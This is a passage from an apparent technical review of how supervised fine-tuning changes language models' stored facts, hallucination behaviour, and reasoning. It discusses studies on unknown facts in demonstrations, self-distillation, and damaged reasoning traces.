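Training on obscure facts lowers α, the attention to the name. When the name gives little support to the answer, the question type predicts the answer better, so the gradient shifts attention from the name to the question type. This shift applies to every question about occupations, so the corrections add up across demonstrations, as they do for a common opening word. Training on famous facts shifts attention back towards the name. In the real Llama model, attention to the name was lower after training on obscure subjects.

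The explanation also predicts that performance will suffer most on obscure test questions, and it did. The two models performed about equally on the most popular fifth of the test questions, then diverged as the subjects became less well known. On history questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 61.4 percent when trained on the half of the data that the base model found most familiar, 58.8 percent when trained on all of it, and 55.6 percent when trained on the least familiar half. The less familiar half may also contain facts that the model never stored, which could do harm in other ways. Ghosal and colleagues ruled this out in their synthetic experiments, but not in these tests on real models.

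### Whether fine-tuning moves the facts

The experiments so far infer storage mostly from answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked inside models before and after SFT with a method called causal tracing, which copies part of one run of a model into another. They first gave a model a true statement, that the city of Paris is in France, and recorded its internal state at every token and layer. Then they gave it the same sentence about Seattle. Finally, they ran the Seattle sentence again but replaced the state at one token and one layer with the state from the Paris run. They measured

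M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

If the replacement raises M, that position carries information about which country the city is in. Repeating this at every position shows where the fact affects M.

For Llama-3.1-8B and its SFT-only Tülu 3 version, the correlation between these maps ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, including one drawn from facts in the SFT data. The important positions were always the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

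The correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's scale to zero before comparing the maps, so agreement about unimportant positions counts towards the result. On two of the seven sets, the largest difference at a single position was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any model would also need the subject and object to judge a sentence like this. The experiment rules out a wholesale move of the facts, but it could miss smaller changes to them.

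States copied from the base model into the fine-tuned model almost always worked, but states copied the other way often failed. Evidently, the fine-tuned model could still use the old representations of facts and had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Du and colleagues made a similar comparison for truth and refusal. For truth, they subtracted the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that separates the two. On the SFT model's states, a classifier built from the base model's direction correctly labeled 85.3 percent of statements about cities, compared with 84.5 percent for one built from the SFT model's own direction, so SFT had barely changed this distinction.

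Removing the SFT model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 99 to 79 percent, while removing the base model's direction had no effect. However, adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, so that direction still influenced refusal. On the whole, SFT changed how the model responds to a request more than how it represents facts, though judging whether a statement is true is easier than recalling a fact from a question.

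### Which layers change

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how much SFT changes each of the successive layers a model uses to process text. They compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their main similarity score is 1 when two models group a set of inputs in the same way. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

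Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers preserve knowledge and that new information overwrites old features in the last layers, but their own swapping experiment shows little sign of this overwriting.

Replacing the first or last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers with those of its counterpart lowered its MMLU score by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. If SFT had overwritten many facts in the last layers, swapping them should have changed the score more. The weight measurements also cover only the attention part of each layer, whereas the earlier research that Du and colleagues cite places facts mainly in the other part, the feed-forward network.

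The layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, in only some layers. On grade-school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent with adapters in one block of intermediate layers and 28 percent with adapters in every layer. Adapters in only the last fifth of the layers did badly, scoring 13.5 percent in the smallest model, compared with 19 percent for adapters in every layer. This fits the limited gains in mathematics from retraining only the output layer.

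### How an instruction selects a fact

The right answer for "crow" may be "black" or "yes", depending on whether the instruction asks for the animal's colour or whether it can fly. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied how OLMo 2 models keep track of which fact is needed. They ran a model on an instruction followed by an animal or an adjective, and saved the model's internal state at the instruction's final punctuation mark. Then they ran it on the animal or adjective with a filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's state with the saved one.

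The right answer moved up the model's ranking, so the state at that punctuation mark must contain a usable summary of the instruction, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call an instruction vector. Replacing the state at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the effects of replacing it at each layer separately, so methods that test one component at a time can miss part of the mechanism.

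Base models form these summaries too. Both before and after fine-tuning, a simple classifier could identify from them which task an instruction described with more than 98 percent accuracy, across 200 rewordings of each. The researchers then traced the strongest attention links from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Different tasks used nearly the same links in the first layers and different ones later, so the summary may determine which links the later layers use.

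Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models can build the summaries but need instruction tuning to select routes with them. The first claim is well supported, but the second seems too strong, because inserting the summary also helped base models and the tracing covered only the smallest models. SFT may strengthen a connection that already exists, much as response tuning seems to.

### Lower scores and lost facts

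Fine-tuning can also damage recall. Lin and colleagues cite results in which Llama-13b's MMLU score fell from 42.5 to 30.3 after SFT on Self-Instruct, a dataset written by the base version of GPT-3. Llama-13b's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after SFT on SuperNI, a collection of academic language tasks. The researchers take these results as a sign that tuning can make a model lose knowledge it had before.

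The source of these figures is *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compares 12 SFT datasets. A later version has slightly different numbers, and the full set of results looks much less alarming:

| Training data for Llama-13b | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 39.3 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 30.7 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.5 |
| The other ten datasets | 42.5 to 50.6 | 28.4 to 41.9 |

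Only Self-Instruct lowered the knowledge score, which the paper attributes to the poor quality of its responses. SuperNI raised that score by more than seven points but reduced the reasoning score to almost zero. The reasoning test required models to write out their steps, and SuperNI's answers are mostly brief. The model had probably stopped writing out its steps, so the low score is not evidence that it had lost the ability to reason.

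Fine-tuning may also raise a model's score on a knowledge test without teaching it new facts. Training on a mixture of the datasets raised the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 31.5 to 44.8, but raised that of the 65-billion-parameter model only from 58.7 to 59.2. The smaller model probably learned to use what it already knew to choose among four options, which the larger model could already do. General demonstrations are unlikely to have taught it enough exam facts to gain 13 points.

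Single examples are just as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues attribute Mistral-7b-instruct's wrong answer about Facebook's name to forgetting. But once a model has started its answer with "No", it is very unlikely to mention Meta, even if the fact is still in its weights.

### Small adapters and full fine-tuning

If SFT damages recall by changing too much, training fewer weights should help. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, mainly on Llama 2 models. They replayed the answers through the base models, as Lin and colleagues did. The adapters changed few predictions, mostly in the first 5 percent of the tokens in each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed more predictions throughout the sentence.

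GPT-4 rated answers from adapter models trained on 1,000 demonstrations as more factual than answers from models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. The adapter models even did better on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical demonstrations. Training the adapters on more data barely changed their scores, which suggests that they had learned how to begin an answer and took the rest from pretraining.

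Ghosh and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors. Human evaluators marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers and searched the training data for them. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model gave an answer that included material from demonstrations about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The evaluators linked 87 percent of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example on a similar concept, but 13.9 percent of 500 phrases from adapter models. Ren and Sutherland had suspected that models borrow from training examples in this way.

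The evaluators had to judge what caused each error, and a dataset of tens of thousands of responses contains many phrases that could match by chance. The gap between the two methods is too large to come from chance matches alone, but it doesn't prove that training fewer weights is what helps. Both methods used the same learning rate, so full fine-tuning may have changed the models more. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had SFT and RL, scored higher than every model that Ghosh and colleagues trained, so extensive tuning doesn't have to make answers worse.

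The length of the demonstrations also matters. A model fully fine-tuned on LIMA's long responses learned to keep writing when it had no more facts to add. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten those responses and trained on the result, the model's answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. Longer answers require more facts, so learning to write them can cause errors even if SFT leaves every stored fact intact.

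### Limiting the damage

Developers can reduce forgetting by continuing some pretraining during fine-tuning. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) found that fine-tuning on facts helps a model answer questions about other facts but also distorts its predictions, and past a certain point the harm can outweigh the benefit. Mixing the pretraining task into fine-tuning and combining models gave much better results than ordinary fine-tuning.

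Choosing which layers to train may also help a model retain knowledge from pretraining, though the evidence is thin. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity on two sets of prompts as a sign of how much their 13-billion-parameter model had retained. It was 14.54 and 13.60 with adapters in the middle layers, and 14.70 and 13.76 with adapters in every layer. The middle-layer results are closer to the base model's, but the two setups differ by only about 1 percent, and perplexity on general prompts doesn't measure factual knowledge.

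The storage figures from Calderon and colleagues are more informative about current models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had been through SFT and much later training, yet at most 5 percent of the Wikipedia facts were missing from them. That figure includes any facts the models had never learned. Erased facts therefore can't explain most of their recall failures.

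## When demonstrations contain facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can also cause errors when demonstrations contain facts the model never learned. A demonstration about an obscure museum shows the model how to lay out an answer, but it also trains the model to produce the founder's name. If the name is already in the model's weights, training can strengthen the link from the question to the name. If it isn't, the demonstration and others like it share only the pattern of answering with a confident, plausible name. The model may then respond the same way to any question it can't answer.

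By 2023, several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that SFT teaches models to hallucinate in this way. Later experiments measured two kinds of error. A fine-tuned model may give a wrong answer to a question it could answer before, or it may invent an answer to a question it could never answer. Unknown facts in the training data contribute to both, but perhaps for different reasons.

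### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To test the suspicion, researchers need to know which facts a model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), the model was the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered such things as where a place is or who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more that they sampled with some randomness. The 170 answers place a fact in one of four categories:

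| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Right with every prompt | Any | Founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Half known | Right with some prompts | Any | Capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | Occupation of Scott McGrew (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Location of Benedict (Hubbard County) | 36% |

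The last category seems reliable, since no fine-tuned model later answered more than 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly.

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions with short answers. Every set had the same mix of 12 kinds of fact, but the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, enough for it to reproduce every training answer. The test questions shared no names or answers with the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

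### Slow learning, then more errors

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the remaining facts. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy was 43.0 percent at the peak and 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

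Deleting the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to peak performance. After 50 passes over the data, however, the models trained without those facts did better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Unknown facts therefore did little harm until the model had learned them.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / N) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / N)

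N is the size of the training set. In the half-and-half set, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), but this is weaker evidence than it appears because many of the data points are successive passes of the same training runs. The comparison with a training set from which the unknown facts were deleted is better evidence that those facts cause the harm.

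The harm also extended to kinds of fact that were absent from training. On seven of these, the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0, so teaching a model locations it does not know can cause errors about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. A third of the test questions concerned unknown facts, which keeps the overall scores low:

| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known questions, stopped early | Well-known questions, 50 passes |
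|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Half known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The results from the model trained only on unknown facts are good evidence that SFT teaches format. Before fine-tuning, the model could not have produced any of its training answers, yet when training was stopped early, it answered 95.6 percent of the well-known questions correctly. It had learned to reply with a short answer of the right kind, and it took the facts from pretraining. When training continued until it had fully learned its training answers, it got only 55.8 percent of the same questions right.

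### Why half-known facts make better training data

Well-known facts are safe to train on, but training on half-known facts gave the best overall score, 43.6 percent compared with 40.5 percent for well-known facts. Most of the difference came from test questions about half-known facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1 to 69.9 percent.

One reason may be that the model already predicts well-known facts, so training on them corrects little. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the base model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. Training on a fact like this teaches the model to choose the answer it has stored over a more obvious wrong one, and this may carry over to similar questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they conclude that SFT teaches more than style, because the choice of training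 facts affects how well a model uses what it knows.

The result seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that famous facts make better training data than obscure ones. Both can be true if moderately well-known facts make the best training data.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B only on half-known facts and then sorted all the facts again by how well each model knew them. Among weakly known facts, none of which were in the training data, 31 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama moved up to half known or well known. Only 3 and 8 percent of unknown facts did so. But 21 and 14 percent of well-known facts moved down. Some of this movement is chance, because facts also change category when researchers retest an unchanged model.

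### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Those experiments measure what happens to facts a model has. What it does without the fact depends on other features of its training data. A model can lower its loss on answers it can't predict by learning which answers are common among them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". For SFT it is

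P_guess(y) = share of unfamiliar demonstrations whose response is y

The same balance set the frequency of "Certainly", but here it applies only to demonstrations with unfamiliar content. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions still covered all four letters, but the correct option for every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even split among the four letters, and the second model's moved towards an even split between B and C.

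In a second test, on trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" replies without regard to familiarity, the model gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. So SFT can teach a model to reply "I don't know" when it should, but only if the training data pairs that reply with questions that the particular model can't answer.

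Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-and-half training set. The model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Per 100 questions, that is 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the model trained on the original answers. It made far fewer errors, but it also left unanswered some questions it could have answered correctly. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 percent.

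Long answers are harder to fix because the ideal response leaves out some details and keeps others. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on plot summaries and asked it about the puppet series *Sam and Friends*, it described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. It had learned how much detail a summary contains and supplied that much whether or not it knew the plot. After they added RL, with a reward model trained to give low scores to unfamiliar claims, the model described the series only as short films featuring puppets. Across all the plot summaries, the share of true facts rose from 45 to 80 percent.

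### How known facts get worse

A habit of guessing more easily explains why a model invents answers than why it loses answers it knew. To find the cause of the losses, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 1,000. In some runs, they replaced every training question about one kind of fact, such as university, with questions about the remaining people, whom the model had never read about.

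Three passes cut accuracy on that kind of fact by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other kinds and on real questions from Wikidata. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind, but much less if it contained some.

Dang and colleagues got a worse result than Gekhman and colleagues did when training only on unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues stopped early, at the best point, whereas Dang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes. Dang and colleagues' model was also small and had only recently learned the facts about invented people, which may have made those facts easier to disrupt.

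The errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts through one reasoning task and tested it on variants of the task. Performance fell by 18.8 percent on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, and by 16.6 percent on variants with similar wording but a different meaning. It fell by only about 6 percent on variants with different wording, even when the meaning was the same.

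The model's attention to the person's name fell along with its accuracy, as Ghosal and colleagues' account would predict. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model made fewer errors on the affected kind of fact and on the Wikidata questions. Ending the training with known facts was a simpler remedy. When these made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Shuffling the same facts into the rest of the data helped less.

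By contrast, in *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to the feed-forward layers rather than attention, because new links between names and facts can corrupt old ones there. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, and the researchers reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention.

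Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, provide further evidence for this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts, training different parts of the model:

| Layers trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
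| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without the unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the right form but learned almost no new facts and did little damage to old ones. Dang and colleagues could still be right that attention to names falls, because changes in the feed-forward layers affect the input to later attention layers.

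Kaplan and colleagues also doubt that a habit of asserting things causes the losses. They taught the model about invented places in real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random labels lowered it by at most 4. In a test with 10,000 places, accuracy fell by an intermediate amount when one or two pieces of each realistic name were replaced with random ones.

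They explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a table that links a representation k of each name to an output direction u for each answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old name by

Δscore = η · [u_y · (u_new − ū)] · (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the step size, u_new is the direction for the new answer, and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for Greece after "Milan", because the model represents the two names similarly. A random label overlaps much less with "Milan". The formula resembles Ren and Sutherland's, with the overlap between names in place of K.

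A general habit of asserting things should have done equal harm with either kind of name, so the experiment is good evidence that interference causes a model to lose answers it knew. It is weaker evidence about the cause of invented answers, because all the real places in the test were well known to the model, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions whose answers the model did not know. A model could also learn a guessing habit that applies only to names resembling those in training.

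Newly learned material can also turn up in unrelated answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes training models on 1,320 unusual texts. The probability that the models assigned to a text's key words before training predicted how far those words would spread. Two changes to the training method reduced the spread by 50 to 95 percent, and the models still learned the texts.

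### Removing claims the model can't recall

If unknown facts in demonstrations cause errors, developers could remove those facts. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched its fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model already knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with the base model Qwen3-4B and 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

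A second model split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. About 21 percent of the claims failed this test, and the second model rewrote the responses without them. In 302 cases it judged that too little was left and wrote a refusal instead.

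One response lost the true statement that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The base model always gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy together. The answer to a question about a Beatles lyric became a refusal because the base model kept naming a U2 song.

Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia:

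| Measure | Ordinary SFT | SFT without unknown claims |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality score | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims in total | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of claims, where the model answered | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The factuality score counts a refusal as a perfect answer, which accounts for much of the increase. Even the last row makes the new model look better than it is, because that model declined to write about many of the harder people. The fairest comparison covers the 248 people whom both models described. Ordinary SFT produced an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims about each person, and the new model produced 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from 49 to 56 percent, but the number of true claims fell by 30 percent.

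The refusals were mostly justified. In 224 of the 252 cases, the ordinary model had written a biography in which fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager, for instance, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. But on 500 broader topics, the new model refused 55 times, and 8 of those refusals concerned subjects that the ordinary model had described mostly correctly. The new model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing.

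Examples of refusals weren't enough to teach this behaviour. Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts with the same 302 refusals, but varied the facts in the other 1,777 responses. The model whose other responses contained only known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The model refused 13 when half of the claims that required knowledge were known, and 4 when none were. This fits the blind-guess account well. If the other demonstrations assert unfamiliar facts, assertion is still the usual response to unfamiliar material, despite the refusals.

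A milder method is to delete claims that the base model assigns a low probability. This lost less information and raised the share of claims that were supported from 36.0 to 45.1 percent. The resulting model refused 3 times and made almost as many supported claims as the model trained with ordinary SFT. Training on the base model's own answers didn't help, probably because they included its mistakes.

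Later training can have a similar effect to filtering. The SFT version of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model refused 9 of the biographies, and 30.7 percent of its claims were supported. After preference training and RL, the model refused 229, and 51.8 percent of its claims were supported.

Becker and colleagues consider their procedure too expensive for large datasets. Fees for the second model were about $44. At the same rate, processing the 2.15 million prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set would cost about $27,000, plus the computation for the base model's answers. A large developer could afford that, but the procedure would also need to handle code and long reasoning better. Nearly a third of the 302 refusals in the training data had replaced responses that contained code, often when few or none of the claims were unknown.

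### When fine-tuning does add facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts if it continues for long enough. PaLM 2-S eventually learned all the training answers it had not known, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned a million invented places. But these results only show that a model can repeat the trained answer to the trained question. To use a fact more flexibly, a model generally needs training on varied wordings of it, as the experiments on biographies showed. Dang and colleagues rephrased each biography in their training set 50 times to make sure the model knew it.

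Current methods for adding knowledge produce this variety automatically. *SPA* (2026) describes expanding a small set of specialist documents into a much larger synthetic set and continuing pretraining on it. The model being trained can also write the synthetic text itself. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025), Llama-2-7B learned about as much from its own paraphrases as from GPT-4o's.

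*KItCAT* (2026) finds that accuracy on the new facts keeps improving with more paraphrases. Corrupting part of the input text during training, which takes fewer resources than paraphrasing, worked about as well as having five to nine times as much data. Combining the two worked best.

These methods mostly train on documents instead of demonstrations, so they are closer to pretraining than to ordinary SFT. They still train the model to predict the next token, as SFT does, but SFT usually lacks enough varied text about each fact.

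The main drawback of adding facts is that it damages the model's knowledge of old ones. Zucchet and colleagues mixed text about the original people into the fine-tuning data, which helped the model recover some of the knowledge it had lost but did not prevent the initial collapse.

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself:

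L = L_SFT + λ · KL(earlier model ‖ current model)

The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and λ sets its strength. The model first trained for one pass on known facts. A copy saved at that point served as the reference once the unknown facts were added. Accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The extra computation comes from running the saved copy on every training batch.

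A similar penalty had almost stopped Shi and colleagues' model from answering, but they used the base model as the reference. Kaplan and colleagues' reference copy had already learned the format, so the penalty didn't discourage the model from using that format.

Self-distillation also worked on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on a set of held-out facts from 82.0 to 79.5 percent, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2 percent and did slightly better on AlpacaEval. Training only the attention layers gave 86.0 percent but a lower AlpacaEval score. Ordinary SFT reduced accuracy much less here than in the experiments on isolated facts, probably because unknown facts make up less of a typical set of demonstrations.

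## Step-by-step reasoning: layout or skill?

Demonstrations can also contain methods, such as a way of solving a mathematics problem. A worked solution has a layout, with separate steps and a marked final answer, but a model that learns only the layout should still get new problems wrong. If SFT on worked solutions makes a model more accurate, the training has either taught it some of the method or led it to use a method it already had.

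The solutions in these experiments can be thousands of tokens long, and other models usually write them. The writer tries an approach, checks it, writes something like "Wait" and starts again. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace.

### Damaging part of a solution

To find out what a model learns from a trace, researchers damage one part of it, leave the rest intact, train on the result and measure accuracy. They need two other scores for comparison, one from before the training and one after training on undamaged traces. The share of the improvement that survives the damage is

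share kept = (A_damaged − A_before) / (A_intact − A_before)

where each A is an accuracy.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 56.7 percent before training. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

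| Training solutions | Average accuracy | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 66% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | none |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | 58% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | none |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% | none |

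Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step has little effect. The table supports a weaker claim. Wrong final answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the improvement. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomising 70 percent of the digits, but there is no common scale for comparing damage to structure with damage to content. Small differences also mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems.

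The collapse when every digit is random shows that content matters. The balance that set the frequency of "Certainly" may explain why the collapse comes only when so many digits are random. When 70 percent of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37 percent of the time (30 percent untouched and 7 percent by chance), and each wrong digit appears 7 percent of the time. A model that matched these proportions would still rank the right digit first. When all digits are random, each appears 10 percent of the time, so the right digit no longer ranks above the others. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

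Shuffling the steps disrupts the logic as well as the layout, since a deduction usually depends on the one before it. The models trained on shuffled steps learned the look of careful reasoning without becoming more accurate. They still wrote long responses and often used words such as "wait". More than 92 percent of their responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

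### Ten demonstrations

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, used far less data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, on just ten solutions, and tested it on five sets of problems:

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
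| Steps in the wrong order | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters in the text | 51.6% |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the solution | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so most of the improvement must come from abilities it already had. The last row shows how much the layout matters. A model that has learned to give only the answer writes no intermediate results to work from. The reasoning score of the model trained on SuperNI's brief answers probably fell for the same reason.

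Yang and colleagues argue that such gains come from imitating a format and involve little real reasoning. They cite research in which leading models were much less accurate on altered versions of familiar problems. But their own experiment changed the training examples, not the test problems, so it doesn't show whether the gains from SFT would survive altered problems. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a little evidence that some would. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, they report that models trained on about 1,000 traces did reasonably well on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered grade-school problems.

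The same ten solutions helped the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B just as much, raising its score from 24.1 to 46.9 percent on a slightly larger group of tests. The other base models gained less: Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6 to 11.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at 59.2 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models can't use the format and strong ones already have it. A simpler explanation for the larger models is that the training barely changed them. For models above 7 billion parameters, they trained only small adapters, at about a fourteenth of the learning rate Li and colleagues used for adapters.

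### A thousand good solutions

Two projects in early 2025 applied LIMA's approach to reasoning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult, varied questions from a pool of 59,000 and had a Gemini model write the reasoning traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Only 53.6 percent of the training solutions were correct, but the researchers kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

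The researchers also found a simple way to make the model check its work. When the model was about to end its reasoning trace, the software blocked the end token and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added word, it reread the question, counted again and found three. With this method, the model's AIME score rose to 56.7 percent.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 solutions and raised its score on the same competition from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. (The two projects measured different starting scores because they tested the model differently.) They started with tens of millions of problems and kept ones that even strong reasoning models often failed. They also graded solutions on organisation, explanation and checking. In a comparison on 500 problems, a model trained on the best-graded solutions scored about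 15 points higher on the AIME than one trained on the worst-graded. The model trained on the 817 solutions also improved from 27.3 to 75.4 percent on a Chinese competition from 2024, although none of the training problems were in Chinese.

Both teams think the ability was already in the model. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions. It scored 10.0 percent on the AIME. The two models differed mainly in their pretraining data, with the newer one trained on more and better mathematics. Some of the gap must have existed before fine-tuning, but the older model clearly could not learn the same skill from the same solutions.

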